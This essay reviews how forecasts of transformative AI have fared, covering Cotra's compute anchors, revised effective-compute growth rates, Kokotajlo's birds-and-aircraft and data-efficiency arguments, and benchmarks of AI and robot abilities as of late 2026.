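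Forecasters combine better algorithms and more computing into a quantity called effective compute. Tom Davidson, who extended Cotra's model for Open Philanthropy, suggests as an example that one operation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. A 2025 review by John Crox, using Epoch AI's data, found growth of 10.7-fold a year. Physical computing grew 3.6-fold a year, somewhat faster than they had expected, but algorithms became three times as efficient each year, when Cotra had expected a gain of about 30%.

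Cotra's figure came mainly from a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years, reasoning that researchers can tune a program for a simple test but can't yet tune one for a transformative task. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the easiest gains, and matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2020. Cotra had warned that this estimate had received less attention than any other part of the model.

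The error matters because it compounds. Effective compute had to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude from GPT-3 to reach the middle of Cotra's estimates, which takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year but less than 12 at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the new rates into Davidson's model, the model's forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

People still dispute whether the anchors were any good. Alexander argues that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, leaving a sensible estimate based on a human brain and tasks lasting hours or days. A reply, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, objects that estimating how much computing AI would need was the hard part, and that Cotra got it badly wrong.

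A rough calculation partly supports the critics. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, the largest models of 2026 have used the equivalent of about 10^29 operations with 2020 methods. That is more than the lifetime anchor, which Cotra weighted at only 5%, but a thousand times less than the short-horizon anchor. These models already do research-level mathematics. But they are not yet transformative in Cotra's sense, and at the same growth rate they would reach the short-horizon anchor in about three years, so it is too early to say that the anchor was wrong.

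Some people suspected at the time that Cotra's dates were too late. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, thought someone might well find a cheaper route than brute-force training, but stayed close to Cotra's dates out of caution. Yudkowsky expected a new kind of AI to arrive before the brute-force kind became affordable. Alexander thinks no such change has happened, and that ordinary deep learning improved faster than Cotra expected.

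Forecasters now rely more on measurements of AI itself. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and two colleagues extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI doubled their speed, and that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months. On that trend, AI would make them 20 times as fast after about 21 months. A company would then rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The other two made their own estimates, and all three acknowledge that the inputs are uncertain.

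### The argument from birds and aircraft

Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that the brain's complexity, its efficiency and our poor understanding of it are almost no evidence about whether AI is near or far, because all three would be true in either case. He was replying to the many people who have cited them as reasons AI must be far off.

Suppose that a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough for transformative AI. Evolution could not have used that design. A brain ten times as big would need ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal, and an animal with a childhood ten times as long would probably die before it could reproduce. Evolution would instead have favored small brains that used their resources efficiently. It would also have favored instincts, because an animal that learned everything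 from scratch might be very intelligent but have no interest in producing offspring. The resulting brain would be intricate and efficient, even though an engineer with a large power supply could have used the simpler design.

Birds were just as mysterious to people trying to build aircraft in the late 1800s, when nobody understood how birds soared without flapping or stayed stable in gusts. Kokotajlo thinks the ratio of engine power to weight mattered most, and had an assistant collect figures for early engines. The Wright brothers flew at about the time engines matched bird muscle on this measure. Kokotajlo concluded that engine progress determined the decade of the first flight, though the Wrights' ingenuity made them the first to fly.

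Kokotajlo says a skeptic who argues that some property of the brain makes AI hard has to show both that AI needs the property and that engineers are unlikely to find it soon after they have enough computing power. Aircraft never needed a bird's energy efficiency, and although they did need stable control, engineers worked that out fairly quickly.

The logic is sound, but the historical evidence for it is weaker. Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence and asks for more cases. Running points the other way, because in 2024 legged robots were still slower than animals even though their motors easily exceeded muscle in power per kilogram. Power was apparently not the main obstacle to running, and the main obstacle is easier to identify after engineers have overcome it. For AI, though, computing has so far been a good choice for the main obstacle.

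### Learning from less data

Kokotajlo also set out what he considered a good argument on the other side, based on data efficiency, or how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. AI has plenty of data for driving trucks or answering customers' calls, but far less for running a company or designing a new kind of chip. An AI that learned slowly would make expensive mistakes in those jobs, and the world might change before it had learned enough. So transformative AI probably needs to learn about as efficiently as people do.

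The second half of the argument is that engineers, who had already tried for decades, would not find this ability for decades more. Larger networks learn from less data, but the trend suggested that even networks a few orders of magnitude larger would still need more data than people. An automated search for better learning methods might have to repeat much of evolution's work. Kokotajlo was not persuaded, partly because someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible case about the energy efficiency of aircraft.

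Machines were trained on far more data than people learn from in 2020, and the gap has since grown. Cotra calculated that GPT-3 trained on about 100 lifetimes of text, where a lifetime is 32 years of reading without a break. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had 10,000 lifetimes of play. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, about 5,000 lifetimes of reading. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, so Llama 3 had roughly 100,000 times as much language.

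This comparison is somewhat unfair because a child also learns by seeing and touching and starts with evolved abilities, while Llama 3 learned several languages and far more facts than any child knows. The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, makes a closer comparison by limiting entrants to 100 million words. In its first year, the winning entries scored higher on the competition's tests of grammar and language understanding than models trained on trillions of words. A machine can therefore learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, but it can't learn from them what a 13-year-old knows about the world.

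AI has improved much more at learning new tasks after training. ARC-AGI-3 gives an AI small interactive puzzles without telling it the rules. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes it as a test of how efficiently agents learn unfamiliar environments. Latent Space reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model used actions more efficiently than the foundation's human baseline on 96% of levels.

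This result seriously weakens the claim that human-like data efficiency was decades away, because it came less than six years after Kokotajlo wrote. But the puzzles are short and have definite solutions, so they provide little evidence about whether an AI could learn as a new employee does, from months of meetings, mistakes and half-explained preferences.

The other half of the argument, that AI needs to learn efficiently, has held up poorly wherever training data is plentiful. Self-driving cars are an example. British learners who pass their driving test have averaged about 67 hours of lessons and practice, or perhaps 1,500 miles. By 2021 Waymo, Google's sister company, had driven 20 million miles on public roads and 20 billion in simulation. Its software learned far more slowly than a person does, but by 2025 Waymo was reporting fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same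 cities.

### Why cognition is easier to catch up on

A learner as slow as Waymo's is useful only because its software can be copied, so each car doesn't have to learn from the beginning. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and a 10-gigabit connection can copy it in about 13 minutes. If a developer trains a model on 5,000 lifetimes of text and runs 10,000 copies, the training comes to half a lifetime per copy. A person's knowledge, by contrast, is lost when they die, and the next person needs 20 years or more to acquire it.

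AI also avoids the manufacturing problem that holds back molecular motors and self-assembling structures. A developer can change an algorithm and test it the same day, without making a new object. The factories that make AI chips already existed to serve other customers. Demand has not been an obstacle either, since companies have spent heavily on AI for years, roughly as Cotra predicted.

AI can also make up for inefficiency by using more energy. In September 2026 Live Science reported that OpenAI had used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They worked a total of about 880,000 hours. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 440 years to work that many.

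If each agent drew a kilowatt, which is only a guess, the effort used 880 megawatt-hours. A mathematician's brain uses about 7 megawatt-hours over a 40-year career, counting nights and weekends, so the agents would have used as much energy as 125 careers. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $88,000, which is very little for such a result. An insect-sized robot can't make up for inefficiency by using more energy, because it has to lift its own battery.

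AI does depend on hardware manufacturing, which remains far behind biology. A child grows a brain from ordinary food, but every copy of a model needs chips to run on, and chips are among the hardest things for a self-copying machine to make. Copying a model is easy only while there are spare chips to run the copy.

### Where AI leads and trails in late 2026

AI is strongest on tasks where a computer can easily check the answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with definite answers, according to Latent Space. AI also does well at programming when automatic tests can show whether a program works. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades.

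Easy checking helps AI in two ways. During training, a developer can automatically reward correct answers millions of times. After training, the AI can make many attempts and keep one that passes. More computing then makes up for poor judgment, much as a powerful engine makes up for a crude wing. This works less well when a person has to decide whether the result is good.

The Remote Labor Index measures some of that less checkable work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When researchers introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Progress has been rapid, but the model still fell short on nearly three in five projects.

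Epoch AI has tried to automate its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that AI failed every task in a first attempt in February. By October, the two leading models earned an average of 65% of the available marks on an expanded set of tasks. A month later, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

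The models' failures are more informative than their scores. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that preference can't improve much by making a hundred attempts, because it may not recognize the best one. However, these results come from one organization that graded a small number of tasks by its own standards, so they may not hold for other offices.

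*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, calls Claude Fable 5.2 “jagged AGI”, meaning artificial general intelligence with uneven abilities. People's abilities are uneven too, but few people who could help prove a famous theorem would struggle to tell which of two reports was better.

Physical skill is further behind. A humanoid robot can now outrun any person over 100 metres, but running on a flat track takes little understanding of the surroundings. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested AI on 50 household chores in a detailed simulation. The winner scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished chores, even though the organizers had supplied about 200 demonstrations of each chore and a person usually needs only one or two. That score is a year old, and robots have probably improved since.

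Robots gain less from the advantages that help AI elsewhere. An AI agent working on mathematics can test thousands of ideas without breaking anything, but a robot learning to wash dishes has to complete each attempt physically, and someone has to replace the plates it breaks. Simulation is faster, but simulators still model soft, tangled and slippery things badly. Developers may need to solve each chore only once because they can copy a robot's program as easily as other software, but manufacturers still have to build each robot.
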